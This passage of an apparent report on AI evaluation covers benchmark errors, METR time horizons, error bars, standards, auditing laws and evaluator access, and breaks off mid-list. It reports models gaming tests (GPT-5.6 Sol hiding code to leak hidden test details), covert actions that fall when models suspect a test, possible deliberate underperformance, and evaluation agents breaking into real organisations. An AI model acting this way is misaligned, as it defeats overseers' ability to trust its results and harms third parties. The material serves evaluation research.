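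According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the correction left the ranking of models much the same but raised every model's score. A customer could therefore have relied on the old version to choose between two models, but it would have misled a company that had promised extra safeguards above a certain score, because the errors made every model look weaker than it was. In a test for dangerous abilities, underestimating a model is more harmful than overestimating it.

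### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A test also stops working when models can do nearly everything on it. METR tried to avoid this with a measure that has no maximum score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

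METR first pays professionals to do the tasks, which are mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. If nobody has finished a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

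*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. For each model, the fit finds the 50 per cent horizon, *h*, and a second number, *β*, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6 would succeed half the time on 12-hour tasks, but 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 70 minutes or less.

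A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a model doesn't have a 50% chance on every 12-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third.

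To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. The task set it introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for just five of those. None was longer than 30 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that when METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability ended.

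With so few informative tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. To check its method, METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which moved the point of 50% success to longer tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published cut the estimate to about 7 hours, mostly because the model had done unusually well on a few of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

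The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that the time one person takes is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length, and a researcher's estimate is usually within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are more likely than others to have been overestimated, which probably inflates the horizons of the best models.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. That limit came from the tasks METR was using at the time. In November METR released an update that added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, METR's researchers reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities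 most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### One model, three scores

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into a problem that longer tasks would not have solved. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted its attempts to cheat. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. On one task, Sol hid code in its draft submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

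| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which left almost nothing to constrain the curve.

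Each rule measures something slightly different. Counting cheating as failure shows what the model achieved by permitted means, but it can understate the model's ability, because the model might have managed the task honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating keeps only the rest, which may not be typical. The amount of cheating also varies with how testers word the instructions.

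METR (2026) considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

### How to put an error bar on a score

Even a sound test, taken honestly, would give a somewhat different score with a different set of questions. An error bar shows how large that difference is likely to be. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent on the hardest tier of the corrected FrontierMath. Epoch scores models on the 41 private problems in that tier, so this corresponds to 36 right answers. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is

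√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.88 × 0.12 / 41) ≈ 0.05

or about five percentage points. Doubling it gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 78 to 98 per cent. The formula is crude for so few questions and so high a score, and a better one, the Wilson interval, gives 74 to 95. A rival that scored 80 per cent might well be just as good.

On the 285 private problems in the easier tiers, where Fable 5 scored 87 per cent, the margin of error is only about four points either way. A tester needs four times as many questions to halve a margin of error, which is expensive when mathematicians have to write each question or somebody must spend several days finding out how long a task takes.

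If two models answer the same questions, testers can compare them more precisely by going question by question, since a difficult set lowers both scores. This helps only a little with time horizons. METR (2026) advises readers not to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best.

The simple formula also treats every question as independent, but METR's 228 tasks come from only about 80 families of similar tasks. METR therefore uses a bootstrap. It repeatedly draws families at random from its set, then tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks, and recalculates the horizon each time. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval. Increasing the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But replacing some of the tasks also shifted the estimates themselves. GPT-5's horizon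 rose by 55 per cent, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed.

An error bar covers only random variation from sampling. The interval around a score on the old version of FrontierMath would not have shown that two-fifths of the problems had errors.

The number of tries affects these scores, as it does attack success rates. In Epoch's 2025 experiment, GPT-5 solved 29 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath's easier tiers in a single run, but 46 per cent at least once in 32 runs. The single-run figure is more useful to a mathematician who wants an answer today, but the 32-run figure may matter more in a test of dangerous abilities, because a criminal can keep trying.

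Published results often lack this kind of detail. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected over 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5 per cent of cases, the published record lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the test. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was usually nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent about half the time. Some of these differences may be legitimate, since testers use different prompts and tools, but a reader who doesn't know the settings can't tell.

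### Scores that do not carry over

Repeating a test does not help if it measures the wrong thing. In 2025 a team led by the Oxford Internet Institute had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The experts checked construct validity, which is how well a test measures an abstract quality such as reasoning or harmlessness. About half of the benchmarks relied on vague or contested definitions of that quality. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models.

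The review also found tests that measured several things at once. For example, a model might solve a logic puzzle but score badly because it got a complicated answer format wrong. People also drew much broader conclusions from some benchmarks than the results supported. Passing a multiple-choice medical exam shows that a model can answer such questions, but not that it can do the rest of a doctor's work. The reviewers recommended that designers define what they want to measure, sample tasks that represent it, and justify the link between the two. They worked from published papers, so their figures may not apply to the private tests that governments and companies use for dangerous abilities. Those tests could be better, but outsiders have had less chance to find their faults.

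The time horizon METR measures for a model can depend heavily on the kind of task. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for tasks where a model uses a computer by looking at the screen. One of its researchers put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we learn "almost nothing" from METR's measure about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR concedes much of the first point. Its tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can mark, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. Models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. In the November update,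 METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. As for the sample, METR says its contractors average about five years of relevant experience but probably take longer than someone who already knows the project.

Witkin is right that nobody should read the hours on METR's chart as hours of ordinary office work, but he goes too far if he means that the measure is meaningless. A model that solves longer tasks from the same set than its predecessor did is better at that kind of programming, even if the people METR timed were unusually slow or fast. The chart cannot show how much of the improvement extends to work that a program cannot grade.

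Researchers who spoke to NPR in September 2026 for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* had similar doubts about tests of behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it was very hard to make results informative about settings other than the one tested. Anka Reuel of Stanford, who co-led the study of published results, said people had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well. In her view, each step from a single model to a product to several AI agents working together adds sources of variation that make the final result less accurate.

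Neither thought the work was useless. Mallen said there was fairly strong evidence that when current systems game a task, they don't do it for the sake of a long-term goal. That claim covers only current models, and testers have many examples of such gaming to support it. Predicting how a new model will behave in a new setting is much harder.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a boiler, a car can be designed to perform better during an inspection than in normal use. In 2015, after researchers had measured much higher emissions on the road, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data includes descriptions of tests and its training includes many artificial tasks.

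In a 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid "covert actions", such as secretly withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. The models were trained to read a set of principles against such behaviour and reason about them before acting. In 26 kinds of test not used in the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

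This looked like a large improvement in honesty, but the models often mentioned in their private reasoning that the situation might be a test, and the training had made such remarks more common. To see whether this affected the models' behaviour, the researchers altered the reasoning. The models took fewer covert actions when it was changed to say the situation was a test, and more when it was changed to say the situation was real. The researchers concluded that recognising the tests might account for part of the improvement, but they could not tell how much. Their method also detects only awareness that a model puts into words.

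By 2026, models' awareness of being tested had begun to stop some tests altogether. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published that February, Apollo tested early versions of the model and found that it mentioned being tested very often. Apollo thought it could learn little about how the model would behave outside a test without substantial further experiments. In June, METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that testers were losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

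METR found Sol's misconduct reassuring in one respect. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught it, so METR reasoned that the same monitoring would probably catch something worse. If later models appeared much better behaved, METR could become more worried, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The argument is reasonable, but it shows that a behavioural test can settle little by itself, because a clean result could come from a well-behaved model or from one that hides its misbehaviour. METR says that telling them apart takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

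Tests of ability are less affected when a model recognises that it is being tested. The model still has to be able to hack to pass a hacking test, so a pass remains good evidence of ability. Recognition could distort the result only if the model failed on purpose.

### Tests that reached real organisations

To test how well a model can hack, testers normally build an imitation network, cut off from the internet, that the model can break into without hurting anyone. If they leave a connection open by mistake, the model may attack a real network instead.

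Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that this kind of mistake had happened to it. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic later paused external hacking evaluations while it improved its precautions. In July, agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation also attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

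These organisations had not agreed to take part in a test. The results are also hard to interpret, because a real network may be easier or harder to break into than the one the testers had prepared, so a score for the planned task no longer means much. But the incidents did show that the models could break into working organisations, which an isolated test could not have shown.

Much of the remedy is ordinary engineering. Testers can check from inside the imitation network whether anything outside it responds before a test starts, then watch the traffic while the test runs. But good isolation makes a test less realistic. A model may notice that a network has no internet connection, no other users and a suspiciously convenient weakness. Testers may add working websites and live tools to make the situation more believable, but each addition creates another way for a mistake to reach real people.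 As models get better at hacking and at spotting a fake, it becomes harder to make a test both convincing and safe.

### Immaturity, or a science that corrects itself

Three experts checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified, yet at least a sixth of the problems were still faulty. OpenAI then recommended a replacement with an even larger share of faulty problems. FrontierMath had six times as many errors as Epoch first estimated. All three benchmarks were prominent and came from strong teams, so less well-known tests may be no better. Meanwhile, buyers and officials had been relying on scores from benchmarks that nobody had checked thoroughly.

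Yet Epoch, METR and OpenAI found and published these mistakes themselves, in tests they had built or promoted. METR corrected a statistical error that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20 per cent, then listed other reasons its estimates might be too high. Regnault's tests of mercury thermometers likewise made thermometry look worse at first, but later improved it.

Checking is also starting to take less human effort, because AI can do part of it. AI raised the first flags in Epoch's review of FrontierMath, and OpenAI's agents could run code and compare failed attempts across hundreds of tasks. Engineers reviewing the same tasks found more faults than the agents did, so people still have to do some of the work. Evaluators have also begun to share what they learn. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces the first guidance from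 a network of government institutes, with advice on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full ability and making results comparable.

The second reading fits the benchmarks better. Wrong answer keys, missing error bars and a shortage of long tasks are familiar problems with known remedies, and evaluators corrected several of them within months once they looked. Problems with boilers took longer to correct, but it would have been better to check the benchmarks before people relied on the scores.

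The comparison with thermometry fits tests of behaviour much less well. Regnault could expose a bad thermometer because heat affected it in the same way whether or not he was testing it. An evaluator who suspects that a model is reacting to the test has no independent reading to compare the result with, and this suspicion grows as models improve. Premise (3) of the pessimistic argument, that AI evaluation is immature, is therefore a stronger objection to some results than to others. Even now, a demonstration that a model can do something dangerous deserves considerable trust if testers have checked for cheating, while a report that a model behaved well throughout its tests deserves much less.

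## Standards for evaluations and for evaluators

Regulators have few agreed rules for judging whether an evaluator did the work well. Abdu and Jacobs, in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, argue that policymakers nevertheless invoke evaluations as if they were standards. Experts normally set a standard by deliberating and reaching a consensus, whereas AI evaluations are tools for developing models, often written by a single team.

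A standard could specify how testers run a test, what they report, what conditions they work under, or who counts as a qualified evaluator. By late 2026, governments, developers and evaluators had published guidance on the first three, nearly all of it voluntary. They had little more than proposals for evaluator qualifications, although several American states had already passed laws that depend on those qualifications.

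### How to run a test

Governments have written the most detailed guidance. NIST, the American standards agency, published a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software marks the answers. *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft with advice for third-party evaluators. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya.

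Following NIST, the network names three aims for the design of a test: comparability, external validity and cost control. For comparability, evaluators should mark every model's answers in the same way, but they need not always give every model the same prompt. If they want to know the most a model can do, a shared prompt that suits one model and confuses another would make the comparison unfair. External validity means that the test should resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. Cost control matters because extra questions and repeated attempts make a result more precise, but outside evaluators often have little money to pay for them.

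Nobody has to follow this advice, and the American part of the work is voluntary by design. NIST reports that in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards.

The bigger gap is that the network left out red-teaming, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do something, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also left out how to build a new test and how to interpret a result. Decisions about dangerous models depend heavily on these topics. The network points evaluators to separate guidance on some of them, such as METR's protocol for testing agents, but an evaluator who needs guidance on all of them has to assemble it from several authors.

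NIST has also proposed a broader standard for testing AI, which it would hand over to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. NIST said the draft would avoid detailed recommendations on methods because they were changing fast. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, asked in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) for an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI, since its members had developed practices that matter less for simpler systems.

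### A test of 200 laboratory questions

An example shows what the network's advice would change. Suppose an outside evaluator has 200 questions about finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, a skill that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 60 per cent or more. The evaluator runs the questions once with a standard prompt. The model gets 104 right, or 52 per cent, and the evaluator reports that the model is below the threshold.

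An evaluator who followed the network's advice would first write down what the score should measure, which here is skill at spotting errors on paper. Doing the work in a laboratory takes more than that skill, so the report should not claim that the score measures a person's or model's full ability to do it. The evaluator would also read some of the questions and check whether they had been public long enough for the model to have trained on them.

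Next, the evaluator would divide the questions into three sets. The network suggests two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting the prompt and settings, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final run. In this case that could mean 4, 150 and 46 questions.

The evaluator reads the model's first four replies and finds that it refused two of the questions. The original run had counted every refusal as a wrong answer, so it partly measured the model's tendency to refuse. The network asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice. Because this test is meant to measure the model's knowledge, the evaluator obtains a version without safeguards and then tries different prompts on the 150 questions. If another language model marks the answers, human experts check a sample of its marks.

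The model gets 30 of the 46 held-back questions right, or 65 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 51 to 77 per cent. The developer can no longer treat the model as safely below the threshold.

The separate final set prevents a common mistake. If the evaluator had tried twenty prompts on all 200 questions and reported the best score, part of the improvement would have been luck. But a final set of 46 questions gives a wide interval. The network notes in a footnote that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each set matters more. If the evaluator had adjusted the prompt on only 50 questions and kept 146 for the final set, the same success rate would have given an interval of 57 to 72 per cent.

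Both intervals include 60 per cent, and the network does not advise developers on what to do in that case. A developer could write more questions, or add the safeguards unless the whole interval fell below the threshold. Somebody has to choose between these rules before the test, because afterwards the developer will know which is cheaper.

### What to report

The network's members also wrote companion posts on questions that the joint document left open. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, proposes that every report should contain at least the following:

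- the purpose of the evaluation and the kind of use it applies to
- what the evaluator measured, and how
- the exact version and settings of the model
- the limits of the result, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflict of interest, such as a relationship with the developer

The institute would have almost every report express that uncertainty as a confidence interval.

Evaluators should also withhold some material. A set of questions about making weapons could help someone make one, and a full account of a successful attack on a model's safeguards is a set of instructions for repeating it. The institute suggests three levels of disclosure: a general description for the public, more detail for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and full details of vulnerabilities for the developer, who has to fix them. Evaluators should keep some ordinary test questions private too, so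 that future models aren't trained on them. How many is still in dispute. Holding back a small share may not be enough, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

These proposals are not binding. CAISI has published a report template, and *PREP-Eval v1.0* sets out a protocol in which evaluators register their plan before the test and explain any departure from it. That would help a reader notice if an evaluator ran five tests and reported only the two that went well. The UK AI Security Institute lists how flexible templates should be among the questions the network has not settled. A strict template makes reports easy to compare, but it may not suit both a multiple-choice test and a month of red-teaming.

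Signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have a firmer commitment. According to the network, the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test supports its own conclusion), external validity (the conclusion carries over to real use) and reproducibility (someone else can repeat the work). The requirement does not specify how much evidence would be enough for any of the three.

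### The conditions evaluators work under

A careful evaluator can still produce a weak result if the developer allows only three days for the work or forbids publication. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys that found auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections. Researchers who probe a model without permission may lose access to it or receive legal threats.

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, published AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the minimum conditions of a third-party evaluation. It covers independence, access and transparency. Anyone who directly owns equity in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does, must stay out of the evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues endorse this rule. They also cite AEF-1 on two common obstacles: developers who withhold information about how they built a model,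 and developers who demand results too quickly for an evaluator to reach a confident conclusion.

An evaluator can refuse work that falls short of AEF-1, but it cannot make a developer offer better terms, because the developer can hire an evaluator that has not adopted the standard. The standard would put more pressure on developers if customers or regulators disregarded evaluations that did not meet it.

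The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, distinguishes three purposes of third-party assessment. In *confirmation*, outsiders check the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining whether its evidence supports its conclusion. In *robustness* assessments, they test the model with methods of their own choosing, including attacks on its safeguards. In *supplementation*, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example by designing a biosecurity test for internal use.

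These purposes provide different amounts of reassurance. A company that hires biologists to help with its own tests can truthfully say that outside experts took part, even if nobody outside has checked its conclusion. Confirmation checks that conclusion, but within the developer's framework, so it may miss a danger the developer never considered. A robustness assessment is more likely to reveal such a danger if the outsiders choose good methods. A report that a third party assessed a model therefore means little unless the developer states the purpose. The forum presents the three purposes only as what its members do or have considered, and it lets members decide when outside assessment is appropriate.

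Brundage and colleagues propose grading outside assessments by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the higher levels they check more for themselves and allow for the possibility that the company is lying. The table's cost estimates are rough, and the dates for levels above the lowest assumed that investment would come promptly.

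| Level | Time and access | What it could detect | What it would miss | Cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some private information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already in use |
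| 2, moderate | Months; internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting; policies the company ignores | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Highly sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
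| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At the lowest level of assurance, an auditor might report after three weeks of testing that it found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the next level, moderate assurance, the auditor might report that it repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a minimum for all frontier developers and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They acknowledge that some industries would not call the lowest level an audit.

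The level describes how thorough the auditors were. An audit at a high level could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are bad, and a customer who sees only the number could mistake it for a safety rating.

The scale also needs testing. Auditors with more time and access plausibly catch more problems, although more access would not make an invalid method valid. Nobody has measured how much more a moderate-assurance audit catches than a limited one. Researchers could do so by planting known problems in a company's models and records as positive controls.

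### Who counts as qualified

Almost anyone can offer to evaluate an AI system. ISO and IEC have a 2025 standard for organisations that audit AI *management systems*, meaning a company's policies and procedures for handling AI. But such an auditor could certify that a company has a procedure for testing its models without being able to tell whether the tests are any good. The Frontier Model Forum says standards for qualifying and accrediting assessors of frontier models are at an early stage.

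Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialty endorsements. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise approve an organisation only for defined kinds of work, so a firm qualified to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically test a model's hacking ability. If no single firm had all the necessary skills, several could work together under one that took responsibility.

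For now, Kalkar and colleagues would have the approving body judge what it can already check: an organisation's technical and subject expertise, and whether it documents and controls the quality of its work. As validated methods appeared, the body would require evaluators to use them. It would also inspect a random sample of finished evaluations, along with those that had the most serious consequences or drew credible complaints. It could order unsupported work to be redone at the evaluator's expense, and could withdraw its approval after serious or repeated failures.

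The people proposing these rules have a stake in them. The Frontier Model Forum represents the companies that outsiders would examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* was written partly by people who work for organisations that could become auditors, and the AI Evaluator Forum represents evaluators. Their proposals may still be good, since they know the work, but their interests are a reason to give the final decision to someone else. Customers, insurers and people harmed by AI have had a smaller part in the drafting so far.

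### The laws that call for evaluators

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the voluntary Code of Practice offers them a recognised way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, with some exceptions, including when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. That exception could apply often while qualified evaluators are scarce.

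The European Commission can also evaluate models itself, but the AI Act is vague about what access the Commission may demand. A draft rule would specify that this includes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed the draft in April 2026.

American legislators have mostly turned to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check whether AI systems meet stated criteria. The table shows the position in October 2026, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

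| Law or bill | Status | What it does | Who decides which evaluators qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Lets organisations apply to become IVOs; no developer has to use one | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register by 2029 | The same agency runs the register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Sets up a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection |
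| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Not specified |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Commissions a study of whether IVOs would be useful | Not applicable |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Would create a voluntary licence | State attorney general |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Would have IVOs audit frontier models every six months | CAISI |
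| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Would require assessments of very large frontier developers every six months | Department of Commerce |

Of the enacted American laws in the table, only Illinois's requires developers to undergo an evaluation. California requires would-be IVOs to show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Connecticut encourages evaluation by letting companies that pass use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues them. The federal discussion draft would make evaluators immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, and would override some state laws on AI.

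Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these measures concentrate on frontier developers and on catastrophes. They think the need for an evaluation depends on how people use a model. An employer may need an independent evaluation if it uses a model to screen job applicants, but may not if it uses the same model to draft emails. They also criticise a draft bill that Anthropic has offered to Congress. Under it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model. The criticism is partly fair, because many more people will encounter the ordinary harms that fall below such a threshold. But the argument for outside testing is strongest where a single failure could be disastrous, and a field with few evaluators can reasonably start there.

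### Whether the law has run ahead of the standards

Illinois has ordered audits before anyone has agreed on the criteria auditors should use. Its law requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but it names nobody to judge their competence. A developer could choose an undemanding auditor, pass, and advertise the result. The American steamboat law of 1838 had the same gap. It also left inspectors dependent on boat owners for their fees, a problem Illinois has at least tried to avoid.

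Without an industry standard, an auditor can still hold a company to its own promises. If a developer has said that it will run certain tests and add safeguards above a certain score, an auditor can check whether it did. Brundage and colleagues include this kind of checking in their proposal. It would not catch inadequate promises, however, and it gives a company a reason to promise less. Their proposal therefore also has auditors judge companies against regulations and industry best practice, which again requires a standard.

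A legal deadline can lead people to write the standard. Massachusetts enforced boiler rules seven years before American engineers published a national code. Illinois's deadline for developers is 2028, and the FRONTIER AI Act would instruct CAISI to write evaluation standards alongside the new duty. But Massachusetts published its own technical rules, and Illinois has not yet done so.

An early mandate does the most damage when an auditor has to answer a question that no method can answer, because the auditor is then under pressure to turn weak evidence into a pass. Kalkar and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists, and would let them conclude that the evidence is insufficient, so a developer could not pass by withholding information. Under these rules, audits in 2028 could be useful even if some of their most important findings were that the answer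 is unknown.

### Whether early standards would preserve weak methods

Writing the standards sooner also carries a risk, because a required test may later prove faulty. If a law in late 2024 had named SWE-bench Verified as the test of programming ability, developers would still have had to report their scores on it in 2026, after OpenAI had abandoned it as faulty. They would also have had a strong incentive to train their models for that test.

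Most people writing guidance have recognized this danger. NIST avoided prescribing methods in its proposed standard, and the EU code calls for validity and reproducibility without naming a benchmark. The Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming. But flexible requirements are much easier to dispute than a named test with a pass mark, because two auditors may disagree about whether a test has external validity, and a company that fails can contest the judgement.

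The laboratory example shows how good advice can turn into a bad rule. The network suggested using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions to adjust the test, and explained in a footnote why an evaluator might do otherwise. If a regulator copied the percentages into law and dropped the footnote, an evaluator with 200 questions would have to report the less precise result.

This danger is much smaller for reporting and working conditions than for test methods. Readers of any evaluation will need to know which version of a model the evaluator tested, how uncertain the score is and who paid for the work. A rule against evaluators testing companies whose shares they own will not go out of date when the next model appears. Legislators could make rules on reporting and working conditions binding now, but rules about methods need a way to expire, particularly since leading developers release a new model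 about every two months, by Kalkar and colleagues' count.

Minimal compliance is harder to prevent, because a company or an auditor can follow almost any written procedure without much thought. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing proficiency tests from forensic science, in which a laboratory analyses a sample and the organisers already know the correct result. Sometimes the organisers slip the sample into routine work, so the analysts do not know which case is the test. An AI evaluator could similarly receive a model with a planted dangerous ability and have to find that ability, using any method. This would reward evaluators for finding problems and let them change their methods as models change.

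## Access and independence of outside evaluators

Even an evaluator who can reliably find planted dangers needs access to the model, and the developer decides how much to give. Access widened quickly during 2026, from reading a company's reports to working in its offices. Developers still chose which evaluators got access and set most of the terms.

### What each degree of access can settle

A new model that fails every task in a hacking test may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, failed on purpose or needed more attempts. An evaluator with more access can rule out more of these explanations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time to test it as separate things a developer can grant or withhold.

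An evaluator without early access can only query the product once it is on sale. The product's safety filters may block questions that test its hacking ability, and query limits may keep the sample too small. By the time the evaluator finds any danger, customers already have the product.

With *black-box* access before release, the evaluator still sees only the model's inputs and outputs. But the developer can switch off the filters and supply a version without trained refusals, so the evaluator can tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. Some developers also share the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If the model plans to fail a test on purpose, the plan might appear there, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model is not failing deliberately.

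*Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text. If a model failed to give the right short answer in 20 attempts, the log-probabilities might show that it had a 2 per cent chance of giving that answer each time. Twenty failures would then be unsurprising, and an attacker who tried 200 times would almost certainly succeed.

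*White-box* access is full access to the model, including its internal calculations and the ability to fine-tune it. If an evaluator fine-tunes the model on hacking problems and the model still fails to solve them, it probably lacks the ability to hack.

To answer other questions, evaluators need records of how the developer made the model. Training data can show whether the model was trained on the test, and checkpoints, the copies a developer saves during training, can show when a behaviour first appeared. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being switched off, an outsider needs this kind of access to find out whether the developer trained it for that test.

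Evaluators with access to documents and staff can learn about the company itself, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and what happened after the last alarm. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise when a developer uses a model internally, often long before release. A test of the finished model would come too late to catch those risks.

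Charnock and colleagues combine these possibilities into three access levels:

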